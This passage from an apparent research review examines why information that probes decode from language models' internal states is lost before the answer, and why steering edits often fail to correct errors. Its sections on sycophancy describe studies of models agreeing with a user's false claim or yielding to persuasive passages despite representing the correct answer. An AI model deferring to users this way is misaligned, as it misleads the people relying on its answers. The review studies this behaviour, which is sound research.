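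Their interventions show that the written reasoning strongly affects the agent's choice of action. When they replaced the first part of the agent's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the agent gave that decision's action an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that belonged to its own prompt. Steering the internal states towards a target action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 or so tokens succeeded in 20.8%. These edits targeted the choice of action, not the decoded location or key, so they don't show whether the beliefs that enter $R$ affect what the agent does.

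### What a sound measurement needs

The triage task could support a much better measurement. Researchers could first ask the model directly whether each message contains a hazard and use the difference between its "yes" and "no" logits as a graded score. They could then calculate an AUROC for both the probe and the output. They could also set both thresholds on the same training cases, so that each raised false alarms on, say, 10% of benign messages, and compare the detection rates. The model should receive the physicians' definition of a hazard, and preferably the same labelled examples as the probe.

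The probe would need to be tested on a source it was not trained on, for instance by training it on the physicians' cases and testing it on real messages. The present data contain only 12 real hazards, which is too few for this test, since even an AUROC of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 either way. A new dataset should contain far more real hazards, as well as benign cases that use the same alarming vocabulary.

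Baselines would show how much of the probe's score reflects what the model has learned. A classifier on word counts, a probe on the same architecture with random weights, and a probe trained on shuffled labels would each take little compute. If word counts alone gave a score of 0.96, little of the probe's score could be attributed to the model's understanding of the case.

The last requirement is to intervene on the state that the probe reads. The hazard direction should be derived from the physicians' labels, not from the model's replies. Without edits, Qwen flagged 45.1% of hazardous cases and 15.6% of benign ones, a difference of 29.5 points. Applying Che and Li's installation and removal edits to matched pairs of messages would show how much of this difference installing the direction can reproduce and how much removing it eliminates. The same edits on the missed hazards would show whether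 their values on this direction were already as high as those of the detected hazards. If they were, raising them to the usual level should correct very few of the misses.

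## Where is represented information lost on its way to the answer?

The last section described a model that answered "yes" to every question about validity, although a probe could tell valid from invalid conclusions. Researchers have explained such losses in four ways. The model's output scores may rank the cases well but all fall on the same side of the cut-off. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, may change how the model uses what it represents. The directions that carry the correct answer may differ from those that determine the model's choice. Or later layers may override a correct answer that earlier layers had reached.

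### Good scores on one side of the cut-off

A model that picks the more likely of two tokens answers "yes" whenever its margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", is above zero. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 6, 5 and 3, and three invalid ones have margins of 4, 2 and 1. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. But all six margins are positive, so the model always answers "yes" and gets three of the six right. With a cut-off of 2.5 instead of zero, it would get five right.

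Qwen3-0.6B, the model in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, behaved much like this. Its margins had an AUROC of 0.887, but all 1,200 were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. To test whether the cut-off caused the errors, the researchers fitted a new cut-off on 29 of their 30 logical structures and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. This gave the 81% accuracy mentioned in the last section. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

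The cut-off doesn't explain all of the loss, because the probe still ranked the conclusions somewhat better than the margins did. In the 4B and 8B versions, that difference in AUROC shrank to about 0.01.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as recalibration. It brought the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. So a better prompt can raise accuracy a lot without making the model much better at telling the cases apart.

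Some failures can't be fixed by changing the cut-off. When the prompt specified "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" otherwise, the 4B model had a margin AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. It ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid items the wrong way round, so only reversing its answers would help.

The explanation also doesn't identify where the offset comes from. The cut-off is always zero, and any component that adds a constant push towards "yes" could shift the margins, whether it is in an early layer or the last. The researchers didn't intervene on internal states to find the source. They found an offset of 2.6 standard deviations in the base model, so post-training can't be the only source.

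### A readout that post-training changes

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied a judgement on which the output scores themselves were poor. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Laubrock measures how well the margins separate the two classes by

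$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUROC}),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUROC of 0.24 gives about −1.

Probes had a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The $d'$ of the models' own margins was often near zero or negative. Post-trained Qwen3-8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it usually leaned further towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. A badly placed cut-off can't make $d'$ negative, because shifting every margin by the same amount doesn't change their order. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

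The information the probes read may not amount to knowledge. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes. The cues also differ between genres, since a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats the wrong way round. A model that scores below chance might therefore be applying cues from one kind of text to another, rather than computing a correct answer internally and then outputting the wrong one.

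Laubrock used *model stitching* to find where post-training makes the difference. The base and post-trained versions of a model have the same architecture and started from the same weights, so the residual stream from the lower layers of one version can be passed to the upper layers of the other. The table shows $d'$ on the textbook summaries for two 32-layer models. The tuned version is the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which it learns to imitate example dialogues.

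| Layers | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| All tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower base, upper tuned | 0.59 (first 8 base) | −0.01 (first 16 base) |
| Lower tuned, upper base | −0.50 (first 8 tuned) | −0.48 (first 6 tuned) |

The stitched models mostly behaved like the parent that supplied their lower layers. If fine-tuning had changed only the last step, the upper layers would have decided the result. The Apertus figure of −0.50 needs caution because it is far below those of both parents, so stitching evidently has effects of its own. Stitching therefore shows which weights can carry the change, but not where the model computes it.

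Laubrock then patched states between the two versions at selected tokens. At layer 16, exchanging the states of the text being judged had almost no effect on the summaries. Exchanging the states after the text, at the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference. Base Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.42 with the tuned model's states, and tuned Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41 with the base model's states. By the middle of the network, then, the two versions differ in the information that has moved from the text to the later tokens. In lower layers of Apertus, the text tokens also carried part of the difference.

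Fine-tuning improved the models' answers on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes decoded the truth perfectly in the base models, but base Apertus's answers had a $d'$ of −0.88. After fine-tuning, its $d'$ rose to 4.54, the highest value the test allows. In OLMo 2, inserting the tuned model's layer 12 states into the base model, only for the statement itself, produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could already use those states correctly, so fine-tuning must have changed how the model represents the statement. A probe that decodes the truth perfectly both before and after fine-tuning can miss this change.

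The most direct evidence that training can change which represented information a model uses to answer comes from an experiment on the OLMo 2 base model. Laubrock fine-tuned it on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgements about news articles. When the judgements were labelled correctly, $d'$ on the newspaper segments reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 with random labels. On the chats, it was −0.58, compared with −0.21 with random labels. The answers to individual chats also correlated with the scores of a news probe fitted on the base model (rank correlation 0.68, against 0.04 with random labels). The model had learned to answer from information it already represented, even where that information was misleading. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen after the official fine-tuning, so the cause of that decline remains unknown.

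### Separate directions for knowing and choosing

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, attribute the loss to the geometry of the residual stream. They train a *knowledge probe* to predict the correct option and a *prediction probe* to predict the option the model will choose, both from the same residual-stream state. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these vectors span a subspace. The average angle between the two subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 in the late ones, close to the 88.7 degrees between random subspaces.

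Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the state that gives the prediction probe the scores of the knowledge probe:

$$h' = h + W_p\,(W_p^\top W_p)^{-1}(s_k - s_p).$$

The columns of $W_p$ are the prediction probe's weight vectors, and $s_k$ and $s_p$ are the knowledge and prediction probes' scores on the original state. Suppose the state is (3, −1), where the knowledge probe reads the first number and the prediction probe reads the second. Positive numbers favour option A, so the model is about to choose B although the knowledge probe favours A. KAPPA changes the state to (3, 3).

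The table compares KAPPA, applied at six layers, with two other methods. CAA steers with a fixed mean difference, and DoLA contrasts the logits of different layers. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, BBQ-Age tests stereotypes about age, and GSM8k tests grade-school arithmetic. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model and benchmark | No edit | CAA | DoLA | KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
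|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 65.8 | 59.6 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8k | 32.6 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.1 | 58.5 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8k | 47.8 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

KAPPA is a better way to act on a probe than adding a fixed vector, because its edit depends on the question. Its accuracy gain is weaker evidence that misalignment caused the errors. KAPPA uses a probe trained on the correct answers to predict the answer, then writes that prediction where it can influence the model's choice. The same edit could also raise accuracy using predictions from a sufficiently accurate classifier with no access to the model's internal states. Replacing the knowledge probe with a text-only classifier would show how much of the gain depends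 on the model's own knowledge.

A similar objection applies to the angles. Park and colleagues found that benchmarks with larger angles had larger gaps between probe and answer, with a rank correlation of 0.976 in Llama and 0.619 in Qwen (p = 0.106). But if a model gets 90% of the questions right, the two probes share 90% of their training labels and would probably learn similar weights regardless of how the network processes the questions.

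Park and colleagues argue that KAPPA doesn't simply raise the logit of the favoured answer symbol, because the prediction subspace is 65 to 70 degrees from the directions that set those logits. But those angles still leave an overlap of very roughly 12–18% of squared length, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment on reassigned answer letters, a component of about that size produced nearly all of the effect on the letters. Transfer between formats is better evidence for Park and colleagues' claim. Subspaces from TruthfulQA, with options numbered 1 to 4, increased agreement with the knowledge probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, with options A to C. In free-form answers, KAPPA raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%, a much smaller gain than Llama's on multiple-choice questions.

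### Late layers that override an earlier answer

The idea that late layers can turn a right answer into a wrong one goes back at least to *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). They gave models up to 40 examples with systematically wrong labels, followed by a new case to classify, and used the logit lens to read an answer at each layer. In GPT-J, an older open model, accuracy was similar with wrong and right labels until about layer 13, then fell with wrong labels and rose with right ones.

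Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy on prompts with falsely labeled examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the late attention heads raised it to 47.6%, while removing only the late MLP blocks raised it to just 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to five heads that copy false labels from similar examples. Ablating these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with falsely labeled examples and prompts with correctly labeled ones, averaged over 14 datasets.

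Halawi and colleagues compare each label's probability with its median over the dataset, so a shifted cut-off can't explain these results. But stopping at the early layers recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The shortened GPT-J scored 64.0% with right examples, so 16 points of the original 28-point gap remained. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy with wrong examples by less than one point.

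Newer research on agreement with a user's false claim suggests an earlier cause. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the user's wrong answer began to score higher than the correct one around layers 16 to 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Despite the title, their logit-lens curves show no strong preference for the correct answer at any earlier layer. They tested causation by patching layer 32, the last layer. Almost everything that affects the answer is already in the model's state by then, so we can't tell from this patch where the change began.

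Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated the arrival of the user's opinion from the retrieval of an answer. They used questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly alone but incorrectly after a user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They patched the last token's state from the run without the opinion into the run with it. For comparison, they also patched it into a run with no opinion but with two option letters swapped, which moved the correct answer from D to B. Each patch should restore D once the relevant information has reached the last token. This began around layer 12 in the run with the opinion, but only at layer 17 in the run with swapped letters.

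The opinion therefore reaches the last token before any answer does, and biases which answer the model retrieves rather than overriding a finished correct answer. Chen and colleagues found early heads that carry the opinion. In Llama, ablating a small set of them removed most of the agreement with the opinion, with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

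Vaguer pressure may work differently. When the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", a partly different set of early heads mattered. Probes could read the original correct answer from several of them, and restoring their earlier outputs helped bring that answer back, so Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This result is their closest to an override, though measuring what the heads contribute to the output would be a more direct test.

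*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar redirection when a persuasive passage supports a wrong option. One attention head in layer 17 of the paper's Llama-3 model copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring only this head's attention pattern from a run without the passage raised the probability of the correct option by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 for restoring its whole output. Most of the head's effect therefore comes from attending to the wrong option.

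In the inputs to such heads, probes could still distinguish the correct option from the promoted one. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the heads' attention that raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across four models and preserved at least 95% of the decisions on questions they had answered correctly without it. These results suggest that the models had knowledge of the truth that they didn't use, but the probes and the correction could also work by detecting which option the passage promotes. Once the heads ignored that option, the model would pick the correct one because it ordinarily prefers it.

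Two other papers also find that errors begin in earlier layers than the ones where they become visible, so the layer where an answer visibly goes wrong is a poor guide to the error's origin. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was under pressure from a jury of named peers, the wrong answer became visible through the logit lens at layer 17, but patching began to restore the correct one at layer 14. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports that patching works best in early layers for perturbed prompts, although the signal of failure forms late.

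*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) supports the view that a model can register a claim as false and still agree with it. In three models, the attention heads that mattered for agreeing with a false claim overlapped with those that mattered for lying (correlations of 0.49 to 0.93). The overlap doesn't establish this view, because heads that help write out any answer could matter in both tasks.

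### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ on whether the correct answer is still available in the output scores, and each predicts a different result from an intervention.

| Explanation | Correct answer in the output scores? | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted cut-off | Yes | One constant, fitted on other cases, restores most of the accuracy |
| Changed readout | Weakly, or in reverse order | Exchanging states after the text between versions transfers the change |
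| Separate subspaces | Treated as hidden | KAPPA beats both recalibrated scores and a text-only classifier |
| Late override | At a middle layer, then lost | Removing late components restores an answer already visible earlier |
| Biased retrieval | Never forms at the last token | Removing the early influence restores the answer |

Several of these can be true of one model. Information can also become available only after the layers that need it have run. This happened with the correct sum when models checked arithmetic.

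Recalibration is the easiest test and should come first, since any part of the gap that it closes does not need to be explained by hidden knowledge. Park and colleagues compare KAPPA with CAA and DoLA but not with recalibrated scores, and one of their results suggests that this matters. The correct answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined", but Llama chose it in only 13–27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38–51%. Adding a constant to the score of that option, wherever it appears in the list, might recover much of the 29-point gap on BBQ-Age, which would leave little of that gap for separate subspaces to explain.

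## What does it prove when a readable signal fails to change the answer?

Suppose a probe can tell from a model's internal state that two documents disagree about when a bridge opened. An experimenter steers the model along the probe's direction, but it still answers 1934 and doesn't mention the other date. Perhaps the model doesn't use the signal when it answers, or perhaps it does and the edit failed to change what later layers read. Yuan and colleagues chose the first explanation when steering didn't make mathematical solutions more accurate. But an edit can fail in several ways even if the model uses the signal, so the failed attempts to correct missed hazards in medical advice don't by themselves show that the model ignored it.

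### Ways an edit can miss

A probe finds the direction that best separates two classes, but moving along that direction may not turn one class into the other. Suppose the state consists of two numbers that average (0, 0) for consistent documents and (1, 5) for conflicting ones. The first number hardly varies within each group, while the second varies by up to 20 either way, so a good probe will rely almost entirely on the first. If later layers use only the second, steering along the probe's direction won't affect the answer, but adding the mean difference, (1, 5), will. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with a diagram.

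This shows only that the direction that detects a concept can differ from the one that steers the model. In their own experiments, Beaglehole and colleagues could steer models with the directions they had found by detection, and even made one answer English questions in Chinese. They find this surprising because telling the languages apart is far easier than translating between them.

SAE latents raise a similar problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked latents by how strongly their activity was associated with a model's answer. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero was an edit only a quarter as large, but it raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after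 seeing the results, but their wider results are consistent with it.

The gradient of the output is a much better guide to what an edit will do. If $F(h)$ is the log-probability of the answer and $\Delta h$ is the edit, the predicted change is

$$\Delta h \cdot \nabla F(h).$$

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, this gave the right sign for 91–97% of the single-latent ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. Some of the probes' misses may occur because they read only the final token, and so predict no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens. A null result from a latent chosen by association may therefore just mean that the experimenter edited the wrong latent.

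An edit can also cover too little of the network. Removing Che and Li's refusal direction at one site, or patching only the last token in the blue-banana experiment, had far less effect than making the same edit more widely.

Later components can also compensate for an edit, which researchers call *self-repair*. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit of a word that opens a disclosure. A later head adds nothing while the first is active, but adds 2 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head therefore lowers the logit by only 1, a third of that head's contribution. Experimenters can detect this by recording the later heads' outputs with and without the edit.

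Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report a pattern that might involve such compensation. They studied three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they steered against any one of them, the model still wrote intact recipes and instructions for changing a tyre, but steering against all three at once reduced much of that text to placeholders. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the state by the same amount. The researchers suggest that the other latents compensate when only one is suppressed. But the same pattern would appear if the three latents already held overlapping information and no component reacted to the edit.

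A model can undo the effect of an edit while generating text. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did this in experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, but such recoveries are too rare to explain most null results.

### Opposite effects in different conversations

The same edit can push answers in opposite directions depending on the earlier conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that predicted, just before the model answered a factual question, whether it would say "yes" or "no". With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction pushed answers about chakras towards "yes". When the prompt included a scripted conversation in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god, the same steering pushed the answers towards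 "no".

The effect didn't reverse after a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and two conversations are too few to tell how common reversals are. But reversals could easily produce a false null. If steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 20 points in one context and lowered it by 20 in another, the average effect would be zero even though steering changed the answers in both.

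Probe readings can also reverse during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish true from false answers to general questions. Over the chakras conversation, it began scoring false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its readings on general questions stayed roughly the same. An experimenter who fits a direction on short prompts and tests it in long conversations may therefore be pushing the model's activations the wrong way.

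### A null result on medical questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried 29 ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, and none reliably raised its accuracy. Liu first had the model answer each of 10,178 questions ten times, with written reasoning. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". The label also required more than 200 tokens, but over 99% of wrong answers were that long, so in practice "overthinking" means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. Liu divided most of the other wrong answers into factual errors and faulty reasoning.

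The signal was only modestly readable. The paper's abstract reports a balanced accuracy of 71.6% for a probe that distinguished overthinking from other errors. According to the main text, 71.6% is the plain accuracy, and a classifier that never predicted overthinking would score 66.7%. The probe's balanced accuracy was 62.3%, and it detected 34% of the overthinking cases. Another probe, which distinguished overthinking from right answers, reached 81.5%.

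Liu then steered the model on 1,273 new questions, mostly with vectors pointing from the average state for wrong answers to the average for right ones. At a strength of 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as the state. The table shows some of the results, including two edits other than fixed-vector steering.

| Edit | Change in accuracy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Vector matched to the type of error, strength 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
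| One vector shared by all types of error, strength 1.5 | −12.1 | <0.001 |
| Overthinking probe's direction, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| Overthinking probe's direction, strength 3 | −3.8 | 0.010 |
| Vector from the end of the prompt, strength 1.5 | +1.6 | 0.24 |
| Overthinking direction removed | −3.6 | 0.010 |
| Learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 | 0.025 |

An edit can change many answers and still leave accuracy almost the same. In the first row, the model corrected 32.0% of its wrong answers and changed 17.4% of its right ones to wrong. It had started with nearly two right answers for every wrong one, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When Liu reran three conditions and compared individual answers, 38–56% had changed. Some would have changed without the edit, because the model sampled its answers at random. Its unedited accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, but Liu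 doesn't report how many individual answers differ between two unedited runs.

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs for the task. About 88% of the overthinking vector's squared length lies along a direction shared with the vectors for the other errors, while 99.9% of a direction for refusing requests lies outside the shared one, and steering with the refusal direction did change behaviour. This comparison doesn't support the explanation, because Liu computed the shared direction from the three kinds of medical error. Nearly any unrelated direction would lie almost entirely outside it, including a random one that has no effect on behaviour.

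The removal result is better evidence of an overlap. Removing ten random directions one at a time, on a subset of 300 questions, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and none lowered it as much as removing the overthinking direction did. With only ten random directions, ranking them can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. If removing the direction makes answers worse, the model probably uses something along it. Liu acknowledges that the direction may be necessary for correct reasoning, which would mean the model does use it.

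The timing of the signal is a bigger problem for treating this result as evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. Liu read the states at the end of the response, after the model had given its answer. A signal that appears only then can't have helped choose the answer, and the same direction may mean something else earlier. When Liu applied a correctness probe during the response, it rated 93% of the tokens as more likely to belong to a wrong answer than a right one. At the end of the prompt, a probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%. So Liu never steered with a signal that was both clearly readable and early enough to affect the answer.

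The main tests also left little room for improvement. They used a lower sampling temperature than the one at which Liu had collected the errors, and at the lower temperature the model already gets most of the overthinking questions right. This can't fully explain why steering didn't help, because steering at the original temperature lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on 300 questions.

The title covers only fixed linear steering. That restriction matters because a nonlinear edit, shown in the last row of the table, gained 2.8 points. For this edit, Liu trained a small network to move overthinking states towards the average state for right answers. Unlike a fixed vector, the edit depends on the current state. The gain needs replication, given how much the unedited runs varied. Liu's results are good evidence that adding these vectors doesn't correct medical answers, but they are weak evidence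 on whether the model uses an internal sign of error.

The signal was still useful for deciding which answers to trust. When Liu discarded the 40% of test answers that a correctness probe rated lowest, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. The model's stated confidence ranked the answers slightly better than the probe (an AUROC of 0.635 against 0.610), but asking for it made the answers less accurate.

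### Probes that read the format

Steering can also fail because the probe never detected the property it was named after. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks each in deduction from rules, generalisation from examples and inference to the best explanation. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a different benchmark with its own vocabulary and layout, and one benchmark offered two options per question instead of four. A probe could therefore score perfectly by telling the benchmarks apart.

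To test this, Sahoo and colleagues used a linear regression to predict each state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. Their conclusion that format explains the entire separation is too strong, because each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts would therefore also remove a real signal for deduction. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy is no evidence of a reasoning signal, but the model could still have one. To rule that out, they would need to test all three kinds of reasoning in one format.

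They also steered the model from one kind of reasoning towards another, on at most 15 tasks that it had got wrong. Steering along this direction corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286). We would expect a small difference if the direction encoded only format, but 15 tasks are too few to rule out a real effect.

In the bridge example, a direction that detects a second date in the prompt probably wouldn't make the model disclose a conflict, even if the model's disclosures depend on a real conflict signal. The null result would correctly show that the second-date signal doesn't cause disclosure, but not whether the conflict signal does.

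### Why an answer is easier to flip than an error is to fix

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had more success with steering in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. They gave five Gemma and Qwen models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and had them reason in writing before answering. A mean-difference direction, applied to the models' internal state just before the reasoning began, predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical puzzles, where the written reasoning helped most.

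Adding multiples of this direction while the model wrote flipped more than half of its answers at the stronger settings. The researchers shuffled which option was A and which was B, so the direction can't simply have favoured a letter. Random perpendicular directions of the same length flipped fewer answers, but the share they flipped also grew with strength and levelled off near 50%, as it would if the edit left the model guessing. The gap between this direction and the random ones was clearest in the two largest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which were less sensitive to random directions.

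The edits were large. If Cox and colleagues used the raw mean difference, as their formula implies, the weakest edit was twice the average gap between "yes" and "no" states, and the strongest was twenty times that gap. Many of the flipped answers came with faulty reasoning. For example, one Qwen model, told that Mel finished above Ada, wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel. In a sample of 200 flips, another language model judged that 108 contained both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In 47 others, the edited model invented premises that supported the new answer.

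The experiment applied the edit to every token the model wrote, including those of the answer, so it doesn't show that the model's state before the reasoning had already determined the answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, steering flipped hardly any more answers than random directions did, even on the one task where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9. The experiment shows that steering can change the answers of ordinary chat models, but not that these models use the signal when they aren't steered.

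The contrast with Liu's null result comes partly from different measures of success. The same vector pointing towards "no" can be used on every question to flip answers from "yes" to "no". An edit that raises accuracy must change the wrong answers and leave the right ones alone, and a vector that means "this is wrong" doesn't contain the right answer. Liu's steering changed 38–56% of the answers in the conditions where Liu compared them, so it might have looked successful on a measure that counted only changed answers.

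The two directions were also fitted to different labels. Cox and colleagues fitted theirs to the answer the model would go on to give, so its effect on that answer is unsurprising. An error direction is fitted to labels that depend on the correct answer, which the model may not represent.

Acting on a sign of error also takes more steps than acting on a leaning towards "no", which only requires writing "no". The model has to stop, find the mistake and work out the right answer. It may fail at any of these steps, so the answer can stay wrong even if the signal makes the model stop. Still, a fixed vector can improve correction when the model already has what it needs to correct the error, as it did when Tsui subtracted the direction that marks text as the model's own.

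### From a null result to evidence of non-use

Che and Li's test with common and rare names for the same thing comes close to a convincing null result. Copying only the known-entity latent had no measurable effect, but copying the whole state at the same token did, which shows that the test could detect an effect there.

In the bridge example, an experimenter would first have to show that the signal represents conflict and is readable before the model starts to answer, when it could influence disclosure. The control prompts should also contain two documents and two dates, but the dates should belong to different bridges so they don't conflict.

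The experimenter would then set the signal to its natural "no conflict" value at every layer and token where it is readable. A new probe, trained separately on later layers, should now also read "no conflict". If it still reads "conflict", either another copy of the signal has survived or later components have restored it, and unchanged behaviour would prove nothing. The experimenter can also check the gradient of the disclosure logit along the direction. If it is far from zero, small changes to the signal do affect the output, and the null result needs another explanation.

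Copying the whole state from a control prompt at the same places should reduce disclosure. If it doesn't, the edit may be in the wrong part of the network. Researchers should report the effect on the disclosure logit for each prompt, so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

The interval also has to be narrow compared with the natural contrast. Suppose the model discloses 30 points more often when the documents conflict than when they don't. If removing the signal changes that difference by 0 ± 2 points, the signal accounts for at most about 7% of it, but if the result is 0 ± 15 points, the signal could account for up to half.

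If the model still disclosed the conflict after all of this, we could reasonably conclude that it doesn't use the signal to decide whether to mention the conflict, at least on prompts like these. The signal might still affect whether the model answers 1934 or 1931, which would need a separate test.
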